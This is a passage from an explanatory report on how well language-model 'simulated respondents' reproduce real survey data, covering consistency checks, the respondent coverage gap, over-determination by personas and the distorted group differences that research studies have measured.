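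Exaggerated group differences and the near-unanimous answers that Pew also found are often the same fault. In the earlier example of an invented country with two equally large parties, support for a policy is 30% in one party and 70% in the other, but the simulation has 0% and 100%. Across the whole country, the ratio of standard deviations is exactly 1, because both the people and the simulation split 50–50. Inside each party, the real standard deviation is 0.46 and the simulated one is 0. The whole-sample ratio doesn't reveal this fault, so testers also have to compute the ratio within groups.

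### A check that needs almost no human data

A few errors are visible without a survey. If men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 on average and women rate it at 4, the average for men and women together cannot be 5. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, turned this piece of arithmetic into a test. For each claim, the simulated averages should satisfy

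average = q × men + (1 − q) × women,

where q is the implied share of men and has to lie between 0 and 1. In the example q would be −0.5, which is impossible.

A stricter version requires the same q for every claim on a topic. Suppose the model puts men at 2, women at 4 and the average person at 3 on one claim, and at 3, 4 and 3.9 on another. Both averages lie between the two groups' scores, but no single population could have produced them, because the first implies that half the population is male and the second that a tenth is.

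Neumann and colleagues tried this on a content moderation task, judging how much a possibly false claim could harm specific groups. They wrote 160 claims, asked each model to rate them as a man, as a woman and as an average person, and repeated each request to get a distribution of ratings. They used four prompts for the average person because nobody knows the best way to ask for one. The main results cover six models and four divisive topics (abortion, Black Americans, illegal immigration and LGBTQ issues), which makes 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt.

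On the weak test, a combination counted as consistent if the average fell between the groups on a required proportion of claims. Of the 96 combinations, 12 passed when the requirement was 80%, and only 2 passed at 90%. On the strict test, 19 combinations had a share of men that could explain all the claims on a topic. More combinations passed the strict test than the weak one, most likely because the two use different statistical thresholds. When the simulated men and women hardly differ, the strict test is easy to pass because almost any share of men fits the data. The weak test is then hard to pass, because a tiny random difference is enough to push the average outside the narrow gap between the groups. Anyone who reuses the method should apply it to questions where the groups clearly differ, or allow a small tolerance.

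A silicon sample always passes this check if its national figure is the sum of its personas' answers, because that figure must lie between the groups' figures. The check is useful when the overall figure comes from a separate prompt, such as the direct estimate.

A variation that needs no outside data except census shares works for ordinary silicon samples. The national total has to be the same whichever trait the tester uses to build it. Suppose personas described only by sex give 40% support among men and 50% among women, or about 45% overall. Personas described only by education give 70% among graduates and 50% among everyone else, which makes 57.6% overall if 38% of adults are graduates. The two totals differ by more than 12 points, so at least one of them is wrong by more than 6.

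Neumann and colleagues' other check compares the simulated groups with what people who know the subject expect. Men and women should agree on the harm in "A circle is round", and the team expected them to disagree about claims on abortion. The table gives the women's average rating minus the men's, on a six-point scale:

| Model | Abortion claims (expected: a difference) | Obvious claims (expected: no difference) |
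|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 version | 3.42 | 0.45 |
| Titan | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Mistral | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Llama 3 | 0.13 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | −0.10 | 0.11 |

None of the nine models tested met both expectations. Mistral came closest, but its difference on abortion was not statistically significant. Training the models further on a small set of human ratings, or showing them examples, brought them closer to the expectations but did little to improve their logical consistency.

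This check is weaker than the arithmetic one because it tests only whether a difference exists. On abortion, GPT-3.5's gap of 3.42 points covers more than two thirds of the scale and still counts as agreement. An expectation can also be a stereotype, and a model that reproduces the stereotype will pass. The team's small human survey, of about 1,600 ratings, guards against this better than the researchers' expectations do. Newer models are now available, and both checks take so little effort that there is no reason to rely on the old results.

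### Links between traits and answers

Social scientists mostly use surveys to study how people's traits and opinions are related, for example whether people with more education feel warmer towards immigrants than people of the same age and income with less. They do this with a regression, which estimates how much a survey answer changes with one trait while the others stay the same. Each estimate is called a coefficient. A coefficient of +6 for a degree means that graduates rate immigrants six points higher than otherwise similar people without a degree do.

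Bisbee and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether simulated answers give the same coefficients. They took 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and gave ChatGPT a persona for each, with about ten traits including party and ideology. The model then rated social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), 30 times for each person, for a total of 3.6 million ratings. Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human one. One standard deviation covers a large part of the scale, so this is a lenient standard, but the order of the groups was also mostly right.

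Then they fitted the same regression to both sets of answers, once for each of eleven groups in each year. To compare a coefficient, a tester divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (simulated coefficient − human coefficient) / √(SE²simulated + SE²human).

A z beyond 1.96 in either direction is statistically significant. If the simulation were perfect, about 5% of coefficients would pass that threshold by chance, but 48% did in Bisbee and colleagues' test. Of those, 32% also had the opposite sign, or about 15% of all the coefficients. For these, a researcher relying on the simulated data would have reported a positive relationship where the real one was negative, or the reverse. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate, as one would expect from a model that relies heavily on political labels.

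Generating thirty answers per person shrinks the simulated standard error in this formula without adding any information about people, so Bisbee and colleagues used only one answer per person when they calculated uncertainty.

They also considered this an easy test. The questions come from one of the best-known surveys of American politics, the prompt included the year, and both surveys took place before the model's training ended. On other questions and datasets, the results were significantly worse.

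Too little variation causes trouble even when the averages are fine, and Bisbee and colleagues give a good example from planning a study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between how warmly partisans rate their own party and the other one has grown since 2012, when it was 47.4 points. The usual formula for the number of people needed, with a 99% chance of detecting a real change, is

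n = ((1.96 + 2.33) × SD / change)².

| | Change since 2012 | Standard deviation | People needed by this formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANES respondents | 7.8 | 31.4 | 298 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 | 16.1 | 31 |

Using ChatGPT's answers, Bisbee and colleagues calculate that a study would need 33 respondents to detect the change. That number is too low because the simulated change is too large and the simulated spread too small. With 33 real respondents, the study would detect the real change only about three times in ten. This matters because many careful researchers recommend using simulated respondents to plan human studies. A simulation can help choose the wording of a question, but the researcher should take the expected spread from earlier human data.

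A model update caused the change in answers that Bisbee and colleagues saw between April and July 2023. Stable answers have since become easier to get, at least over short periods. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with 21 simulated datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three human samples from Prolific, for a total of 11,648 observations on 123 variables. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on their research network's blog, reports that the simulated samples became surprisingly good at reproducing their own results from week to week, but not equally good at reproducing people's answers. A seller who shows that a product gives repeatable answers has therefore not shown that those answers match real people's.

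Most such tests cover one survey and one or two models. *Evaluating the statistical realism of LLM-generated social science data* (2026), published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, introduces a broader benchmark, SSDataBench, which compares data from 15 language models with seven real datasets on five types of statistical pattern. Four of the datasets follow the same people over years, including Add Health in the United States and Understanding Society in the UK. The other three, including the US census, are one-time snapshots. The models had clear limitations when the prompt contained only a few traits. Training on social science data improved the realism significantly, though this evidence is preliminary.

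The most useful part of the benchmark is its surveys that follow people over time, since a simulated population may have the right number of unemployed people each year but the wrong people losing and finding jobs. Buyers can use the benchmark as a starting point, but because it tests the models on known surveys, good results don't guarantee accurate answers to the buyers' own questions.

### Whole respondents

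Simulated respondents could do well on all the comparisons so far and still combine answers in ways that real people don't. Suppose half of the public owns a dog and walks every day, and the other half does neither. A program that draws the two answers independently correctly gets 50% dog owners and 50% daily walkers. But a quarter of its respondents own a dog and don't walk every day, and another quarter walk every day without owning a dog, so half of them have a combination of answers that nobody in the survey gave.

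With two questions, a table of the answer combinations would show the fault. With a hundred, there are far more possible combinations than people on Earth, and almost every real respondent's set of answers is unique. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore measure how similar the sets are. They call one respondent's full set of answers an answer profile, and the distance between two profiles is the average of their distances on each question. On a multiple-choice question with unordered options, the distance is 0 if two people agree and 1 if they don't. On a rating scale, it is the gap between their ratings divided by the width of the scale.

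Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, takes four steps:

1. For each real person, find the most similar simulated respondent and note the distance.
2. Take the 95th percentile of these distances, the value that only the worst-matched 5% of people exceed.
3. Do the same with the most similar other real person in place of the simulated one.
4. Divide the result of step 2 by the result of step 3.

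In symbols, with H for the human respondents and G for the generated ones,

RCG = d⁹⁵(H→G) / d⁹⁵(H→H).

If the 95th percentile is 0.30 for the simulated respondents and 0.25 for real ones, the coverage gap is the ratio of the two, 1.2. A second sample of real people would score about 1. Using the 95th percentile makes the score reflect the people whom the simulation represents worst, without one unusual respondent determining the result.

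Kumagae and Kaneko also check whether the simulation contains people unlike anyone real, which the coverage gap does not show. They find the most similar real person for each simulated respondent, take the 95th percentile of these distances and divide it by the same human figure to get the off-support ratio. A ratio above 1 means that some simulated respondents are unlike any real respondent. A ratio well below 1 together with a high coverage gap means that the simulated people cluster around a few typical profiles and leave everyone else out.

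The researchers tested six models on US respondents to the World Values Survey (2,594 people) and the 2024 ANES (5,453 people), using 100 random questions from each. They formed groups of at least 100 people who shared up to eight traits, such as women in their thirties, and generated 100 simulated respondents for each group. The models answered one question at a time, and each prompt included up to three of the simulated person's earlier answers. All six models are small or medium-sized, and their makers offer stronger ones.

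For comparison, three simple statistical programs also generated respondents. The first drew each answer separately from the real distribution for that question, like the program in the dog example. The second, a standard method called a Gaussian copula, kept those distributions and reproduced how strongly the answers to each pair of questions were related. The third, a latent class model, assumed that each group contained two types of people, each with its own distributions of answers.

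| Generator | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | After correcting each question | Coverage gap, ANES | After correcting each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.27 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.22 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.19 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.15 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
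| Each answer drawn separately | 1.16 | – | 1.25 | – |
| Latent class model | 1.11 | – | 1.14 | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | – | 1.09 | – |

All six models did worse than the program that drew each answer separately, ignoring how answers relate to one another. The columns marked "after correcting" suggest why. Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted each model's answers, question by question, until their distributions matched the human ones. This reduced the coverage gap for every model and put all six slightly ahead of the separate draws (1.16 and 1.25). So the models do capture some of the links between answers, but in the original test the errors in their distributions on single questions outweighed that advantage. Even after the correction, no model came as close to the real people as the copula or the latent class model.

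The models failed in different ways. Llama 3.3 had the lowest off-support ratio on the World Values Survey, at 0.72, meaning that its respondents clustered around typical profiles and missed the unusual ones. Qwen had a ratio of 1.21 on the ANES, so some of its respondents gave combinations of answers unlike those of any real person. A campaign that used Llama would overlook unusual voters, and one that used Qwen might write leaflets for combinations of views that no real voter holds.

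The statistical programs had an advantage because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to answers from the same people the programs were then meant to match. A language model that was given none of those answers can hardly be expected to beat the programs, which Kumagae and Kaneko present as reference points, not competitors. The comparison is still informative because the program that draws each answer separately uses only the percentages found in any published survey report. When those percentages are available, a model has to provide information beyond them to be useful.

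Results improved when Kumagae and Kaneko used more capable models (GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro), allowed more reasoning, or put all of a respondent's earlier answers in each prompt. Some of these simulations came close to the separate draws or beat them, but no setting they tried beat the copula. Stronger models have come out since, and their coverage gap is unknown.

Older measures had missed the problem. One common approach computes the correlation between every pair of questions, for people and for the simulation, and scores how closely the two tables match overall. On this score, the program that drew answers separately matched the human data about as well as one half of the human sample matched the other, even though its answers had no real links. Most pairs of survey questions are probably only weakly related, so a table full of zeros is close to the truth on average. Argyle and colleagues'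 average difference of −0.026 in Cramér's V has the same weakness. A tester who wants to check relationships should look separately at the pairs that are strongly linked in the human data.

Computing the coverage gap requires equal numbers of simulated and real respondents. The more simulated respondents there are, the closer the nearest one will be to any given real person, so a seller could shrink the gap by generating ten thousand respondents and comparing them with a few hundred real ones.

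## Why demographic traits do not recover real people

Two women of the same age, education, region and party often answer the same question differently. A persona made of those facts fits both of them, so the model cannot tell from it which woman gave which answer. At best, a simulation can reproduce the mix of answers that such women give. Many simulations instead produce the same answer for nearly everyone with the same persona.

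### The part of an answer that traits predict

The identity behind the narrow predictions in the Eurobarometer test applies here too:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

The traits in the persona, X, can predict only the first term, the variation between kinds of people.

If a country consists of two equally large groups, and 60% of one and 40% of the other say yes to a question, then 50% say yes nationally. With yes counted as 1 and no as 0, the variance of the answers is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes. That is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the whole country and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 within each group. The remaining 0.1² = 0.01 comes from the group averages, which are each 0.1 away from the national average. Group membership therefore explains 0.01/0.25 = 4% of the variance, and the other 96% is between people in the same group.

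A model that always gives each group's likeliest answer makes everyone in the first group say yes and everyone in the second say no. The table compares it with a simulation that draws each answer at random, using the right probability for the group:

| | People | Likeliest answer | Random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first group | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Yes in the second group | 40% | 0% | 40% |
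| Yes in the country | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gap between the groups, in points | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Variation that the group predicts | 4% | 100% | 4% |
| Individuals with the right answer | – | 60% | 52% |

In the earlier example of two parties, giving each person their party's most likely answer gets the national figure and the overall spread exactly right, but it makes the gap between the parties five times too large and gives 40% of individuals the wrong answer. Drawing answers at random from each party's distribution reproduces every group figure but matches fewer individuals. Anyone who picks a simulation by its share of correct individual answers will therefore choose the one that exaggerates the gap between the parties. A method that uses only a person's group cannot match more than 60% of people here. Only information about the particular person, such as an interview, could raise that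 limit.

### Over-determination in the European Social Survey

*Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) measured both parts of the variance for real models. The study took 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and built a persona for each from 31 facts the respondent had given: the country, nine life circumstances such as age, schooling and household income, and 21 answers about personal values, such as how much the person cares about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 questions for every persona, on subjects including trust, immigration, climate and religion. These personas held far more than demographics, so the models had a better chance than usual of matching the real respondents.

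The researchers then fitted the same regression to the real answers and to each model's answers, predicting each answer from the 31 facts. They always predicted respondents the regression had not seen. The share of variance that it predicts, R², comes out high if a model's answers hardly vary at all, so they converted it to a common unit:

explained variance = R² × Var(simulated answers) / Var(real answers).

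| Average over 15 questions | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona explains | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance it leaves unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| R² | 0.192 | 0.695 | 0.731 |
| Correlation with the typical answer | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the actual person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
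| Effective dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The persona produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. Gemini's answers kept only about a third of the variation found among people with similar personas, and GPT-5-mini's kept less than a fifth.

Noise in the human answers explains only some of the difference. On a typical question, more than three quarters of the variation between people would have to be noise for people to be as predictable as GPT-5-mini.

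The "typical answer" in the table is what the regression, fitted to real people, predicts for someone with those 31 facts. The simulated answers followed it more closely than real people's own answers did, but they were only weakly related to the answers of the person behind each persona. The persona contains no information about how that person departs from the typical answer, so a simulated answer can match the person's only as far as both follow the typical one. That implies a correlation of about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to what the researchers found. The regression reached 0.44 with the same facts, so the models also failed to use much of the information they had.

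"Typical" needs a qualification, because both models also got the average answer to many questions wrong. Their averages were off by 0.44 and 0.50 human standard deviations. For example, 33% of people said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 80% of Gemini's respondents and 89% of GPT-5-mini's. One in five people said they were not interested at all, but only one in a thousand simulated respondents did. Before the researchers removed these shifts, Gemini's answers were slightly further from the typical answer than people's were. Afterwards they were 27% closer, and GPT-5-mini's were 46% closer.

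The last row of the table counts how many independent patterns the 15 answers contain. The count would be 15 if the answers were unrelated and 1 if they all rose and fell together. It equals 15/(1 + 14r²), where r is the typical strength of the correlation between two answers. The count of 9.67 for real people corresponds to a correlation of about 0.20, and the models' counts correspond to 0.38 and 0.36. Two answers by the same simulated respondent are therefore about twice as strongly correlated as two answers by the same real person.

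One likely reason is that the models relied on the same few values for many questions. Personal values accounted for 37% of the variation that the persona could predict in people's answers, but 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. The models gave the most weight to whichever value sounded most like the question. On whether the government should reduce income differences, the importance a person gives to equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14% in people's. People's answers depended most on their country.

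The prompts may have added to this, because they listed the values immediately before the question, called the respondent a "consumer" and were always in English. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, so the finding conflicts with Florès's commercial interest.

Anyone with a reference survey can repeat the measurement:

1. Build one persona per real respondent and collect one simulated answer to each question.
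2. Divide the respondents into five parts. Predict the real answers in each part from the traits, using a regression fitted to the other four, and compute R².
3. Do the same for the simulated answers, with the same traits and the same parts.
4. Multiply the simulated R² by the ratio of the two variances and compare it with the human R².

### Asking again and hiding traits

Running each persona several times restores little of the missing variation. Suchecki and Florès put every question to GPT-5-mini three times, in separate sessions, for each of 1,000 personas. Two runs of the same persona gave the same answer 70% of the time. The variance between runs was 0.098, which is 12% of the variance among real people with similar personas (0.808). It is also the wrong kind of variation, because a real person who distrusts strangers more than their traits suggest will probably still do so next month,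 whereas a simulated respondent's deviation disappears in the next run.

In a second experiment with 1,000 personas, the researchers hid the three facts that mattered most for each question, either by deleting the lines or by writing "not recorded" instead. The variance the persona explained fell from 0.427 to 0.230 with the lines deleted and to 0.219 with "not recorded", which confirms that the answers depended on those facts and did not merely correlate with them.

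Real people do not become more alike when a researcher knows less about them, so hiding a trait moves variance from the explained part to the unexplained part and leaves the total unchanged. In GPT-5-mini's answers, however, the total fell from 0.613 to 0.428 when the lines were missing from the personas, while the unexplained part rose only from 0.186 to 0.198. The share of respondents who gave the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%. A buyer who supplies personas with little detail will get respondents who seem to agree more, with no sign that information is missing.

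The model also relied on other facts in place of the hidden ones. In an earlier run that hid only the most important fact, the second most important took its place on 13 of the 15 questions. On three questions, two of them about immigration, the remaining facts explained more variance than the full persona had.

### The same fault with ordinary personas

Personas rarely include values, so a test with only demographics matters more for most users. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, ran the same protocol on 10 questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two sizes of Llama. Their main baseline was a lookup table, built from respondents who were not in the test, that returns the most common answer among people with the same traits.

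The lookup table follows the rule of always giving the most likely answer, and it has the correct ones. It matched 58.9% of individuals on the US questions, and the best language model tied with it. On the World Values Survey, the table matched 38.8% and the best model 27.7%. The rule loses variety in order to match more individuals. The models therefore lost the variety without gaining the accuracy.

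To measure over-determination, the team computed the share of the variation in answers that each trait explains on its own. Political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% in the models' answers. They explain about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Among real Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups.

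Those are the extreme cases. In the reliable runs, the median excess across questions and traits was between 3 and 14 percentage points, and part of that is probably an artefact of small samples. The human shares come from the full surveys, but the models' shares come from about 100 respondents per question. With 100 people in seven groups, a trait unrelated to the answer still appears to explain 6/99, or 6%, of the variation on average. Small samples also widen the gap between the highest and lowest group, so the two- to fourfold inflation of group gaps that Chen and colleagues report may be somewhat too high. But chance cannot produce a figure like 67%, or a gap of 74 points between education groups on a question where real groups differ by less than 5.

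A marketing team that used Sonnet's answers to find the group with the most extreme views would often pick the wrong one. Sonnet's most extreme group did not match the most extreme group among real people for half of the US combinations of question and trait, and for 72% of the international ones. More capable models did not help, as Sonnet exaggerated the influence of traits more than the smaller Haiku did.

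### Flattened and misportrayed groups

Simulated respondents can vary too little within a group, and they can also misrepresent the group. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested for both faults in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, using 3,200 human participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Four models, including GPT-4, wrote free-text answers in the role of each identity. The participants answered as themselves, and some also imitated a group they did not belong to.

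When asked what life in American society is like, the models often gave answers closer to outsiders' imitations of a group than to what members of the group wrote. Wang and colleagues made 24 comparisons per identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. Asked about immigration in the role of a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". The tendency to resemble the imitations disappeared when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

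The models also understated the variety within every group. Across 100 answers per identity, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to choose only three of the five possible positions. The simulated non-binary respondents often complained that others ignored their pronouns, while one real participant described using both "he" and "they". Using a typical name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought the answers closer to those of group members, but a gap remained. The team ran these models in 2023, and all now have far stronger successors.

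A trait can even push answers the wrong way. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, used a 2022 EU survey in which adults aged 18 to 34 scored higher on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 than people of 65 and over. Three models answered either through personas that stated country and age or by estimating the distribution of scores directly. The table gives the older group's average minus the younger group's:

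| | People | Mistral Small 4, personas | Mistral, direct | GPT-5.6 Terra, personas | Terra, direct | DeepSeek V4 Flash, personas | DeepSeek, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | 0.93 | −0.08 | −0.23 | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.37 |
| Italy | −0.89 | 1.23 | 0.05 | 0.65 | −0.85 | −0.86 | −0.31 |
| Poland | −1.10 | 1.37 | −0.14 | 0.39 | −0.59 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.47 | −0.69 | −0.74 | −0.23 |

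Mistral and Terra overstated older people's loneliness in every country, by 0.6 to 2 points. Adding the age to Mistral's prompt made its group averages less accurate. DeepSeek's personas look best, but they understated loneliness at both ages, and in France and Italy the two errors nearly cancelled. In a small French trial with Terra, reversing the order of the answer options changed which age group was lonelier.

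### Which causes the evidence supports

Researchers have proposed three main causes: later training that narrows a model's output, a tendency to give the most likely reply, and stereotypes in the text the models learned from.

The evidence is best for the training. Developers first train a model to continue text, which gives a base model. They then turn it into an assistant by post-training, which usually starts with instruction tuning on examples of requests and good replies. Preference training, which rewards the replies that raters like better, typically follows. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, followed one model family through these stages, using 10,000 answers to six World Values Survey questions from 12 countries:

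| Stage | Exact matches | Spread of answers (people = 1) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| After preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| After further reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Instruction tuning halved the spread of answers and barely improved accuracy. Preference training, which critics usually blame, restored a little of the spread. These results come from one family of models, and the prompt may account for some of the difference, because the base model has no chat format and had to receive its prompt as plain text. But Wang and colleagues also found flattening in a model whose makers had removed moralising examples from its instruction data, which is consistent with this result. *SimBench* (2025), a set of tests of simulated behaviour, found a pattern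 that also fits. Base models were more accurate on questions that divide people, and instruction-tuned models were more accurate on questions where people agree.

Raising the temperature does not undo the narrowing. Ziaei raised it from 0 to 1 in two models that had received extra training on survey answers, and the spread went from 0.50 to 0.51 in one and from 0.62 to 0.65 in the other. Temperature has little effect when a model gives one answer a very high probability. If that probability is 99% and there are two possible answers, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowers it only to about 95.5%. Wang and colleagues tried GPT-4 at 1.4, and its output became gibberish before its answers were as varied as people's.

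It is well established that simulated answers sit near the typical answer for the persona, but the reason is less clear. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary training discourages variety because it rewards more likely text, but this is mathematically doubtful. Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually came next. If 60% of people say yes, a model that gives yes a probability of 60% has an average penalty of 0.67, and one that gives it 90% has a penalty of 0.98. Such training therefore favours the true mix of answers, which is consistent with the wide spread of the base model's answers. A model reports only the most likely answer when its user sets the temperature to 0, as Suchecki and Florès did for Gemini, or when later training has made one answer nearly certain.

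The likeliest-answer rule does not fit every case either. Ziaei calculated that a perfect best guess from the personas would keep about 31% of the spread in human answers on average. The model with extra survey training kept 70% to 87% in five Western countries but 11% in Nigeria. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, it chose "never justifiable" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average in Kenya was 3.44 on a ten-point scale. If training has made an answer unacceptable, it can disappear from every persona, even when many real people would give it.

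Stereotyped training text is the least tested cause. Wang and colleagues reason that online writing seldom states its author's identity, and that text naming a group often comes from outsiders. Their results match this account, but they did not vary the training text. The loneliness results match the common belief that old people are especially lonely, but the researchers say their design cannot show whether a stereotype caused the errors. Terra's direct estimates were within 0.05 points of the real gap in France and Italy, so the model had enough information to get the direction right but did not use it when answering as an older person.

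### Why some tests find exaggerated gaps and others muted ones

Pew's digital twins exaggerated the differences between groups, while Ratto found that models widened them on some topics and narrowed them on others. The likeliest-answer rule can do both, depending on where opinion lies:

| Real support in two groups | Real gap | Simulated support | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20 points | 100% and 0% | 100 points |
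| 80% and 60% | 20 points | 100% and 100% | 0 points |

When the groups fall on opposite sides of the halfway mark, the rule turns a modest difference into total opposition. When they fall on the same side, it erases the difference and also makes the national figure wrong. Real models follow the rule only loosely, but the European data contain both patterns. Where two kinds of real people differed by one point in their typical trust in others, Gemini's simulated respondents differed by 2.0 points. On interest in politics, where nearly all simulated respondents gave the same answer, the corresponding difference was 0.28 points for Gemini and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. Averaged over all 15 questions, it was 1.15 for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini, so the averages alone would make the group differences look about right.

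The gaps between simulated groups also depend on whether the model has been post-trained. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 economic questions from a Pew survey. The models wrote free-text replies as members of six groups, such as Democrats, Republicans and Protestants, and another model sorted the replies into answer categories. The distances between the groups were 66% to 70% as large as among real people in the base models and 2.0 to 2.2 times as large in the post-trained ones. A study is therefore likely to understate the gaps if it uses base models and exaggerate them if it uses ordinary chatbots.

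Base models do not easily solve this problem. Their answer distributions were 25 to 27 points of total variation distance from the public's, barely closer than an even split across the answers (27 points), although their errors were smaller on the Wasserstein distance. The two kinds of model also received different prompts. Companies do not release base versions of their leading models, so outsiders cannot check whether the pattern holds for those models.

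Some of the conflict comes from researchers using different measures. Suppose two equal groups of real people differ by 0.4 points on a scale, and the standard deviation inside each group is 1. The variance between the groups is 0.2² = 0.04, so the trait explains 0.04/1.04 = 4% of the variation. Now suppose that in a simulation the groups differ by only 0.2 points, but the standard deviation inside each is also 0.2. The trait then explains 0.01/0.05 = 20% of the variation. A researcher who compares the gaps will correctly report that the simulation halved the difference between the groups, while one who compares the variation explained will correctly report that it made the trait about five times as predictive.

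A tester should therefore report both the gap in scale points and the explained share for each question. One correction factor will not work for the whole questionnaire. Halving all of Gemini's differences between personas would make those on trust about right, but it would cut those on interest in politics from 28% of the human size to 14%.

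## Questions and groups the model knows little about

A persona describes who is answering, but the model has to predict that person's answers from its embedded knowledge, which is what it learned about people from its training text before anyone gave it survey data.

Training text covers opinions unevenly. Pollsters have published thousands of results on how Americans rate Donald Trump, many with separate figures for each party, age group and race. Hardly anyone has written down how one town's residents feel about a planned bypass, which of two unreleased shampoos customers prefer, or how often people put off going to the dentist.

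A model can therefore lack knowledge in three ways. The question may be unfamiliar, as with the shampoos. The group may be unfamiliar, because few of its members write online or because most text about them comes from outsiders, and this can apply to whole countries. Or opinion may have changed since training ended. In the Korean surveys that Kim and Cho used, the share of people using generative AI more than doubled in a year, and a model trained on text from before that change could not have read about it. The founder of the British polling firm Convergent Opinion told the New Statesman (2026) that a language model has "no sort of reference point" for how voters would react if the party leaders put on chicken costumes and ran around Westminster hitting people.

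### Famous questions and obscure ones

Verasight, a US company that sells surveys of real people, published six reports on simulated respondents between August 2025 and November 2026. It has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated respondents, but the reports include the prompts it used, and some of the results favour the simulations.

In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) built personas from the demographic traits, ideology and party of 1,500 US adults in a June 2025 survey, and had several OpenAI models answer as those people. The average error on familiar political questions ranged from 4 to 23 points depending on the model. With the best model, GPT-4o-mini, 39% of simulated respondents approved of Trump and 60% disapproved, compared with 42% and 55% of real people.

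Errors within demographic groups averaged about 8 points in that report and 10 in Verasight's later reports. Of the simulated Black respondents, 85% disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of the real ones. The largest error, 30 points, was for Pacific Islanders, according to FlowingData's summary, *real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). That figure deserves little weight because a random sample of 1,500 Americans contains only a handful of Pacific Islanders, so chance alone could move their result by 20 points or more. The 15-point error for Black respondents is too large to be explained by chance, because such a sample includes well over a hundred of them.

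Morris also asked about proposals some US politicians made in 2025 to limit cities' power to block new housing through zoning rules. GPT-4o-mini's training data could not have included much about this debate, because it began after the data ended.

| Answer | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep them unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

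The simulation put the wrong side ahead. Its total variation distance from the survey was 31 points, while assigning a third of respondents to each answer would have given a distance of 10. Morris then added 50 real people's traits and answers to the prompt as examples, and the average error on the familiar questions rose from 4 points to 6.

In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) tried a newer model (GPT-5), told it to reason step by step, and added each person's voting record from official files and opinion of Trump's tariffs. A different set-up was best for each of three questions. The set-up that came within a point on voting intention for Congress was the worst on Trump's approval rating, and on whether to deport undocumented immigrants or give them legal status, the error was 11.3 points. Because election results are public, developers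 will be tempted to tune a simulation until it reproduces the last one. In this test, such tuning would have made the estimate of Trump's approval rating worse.

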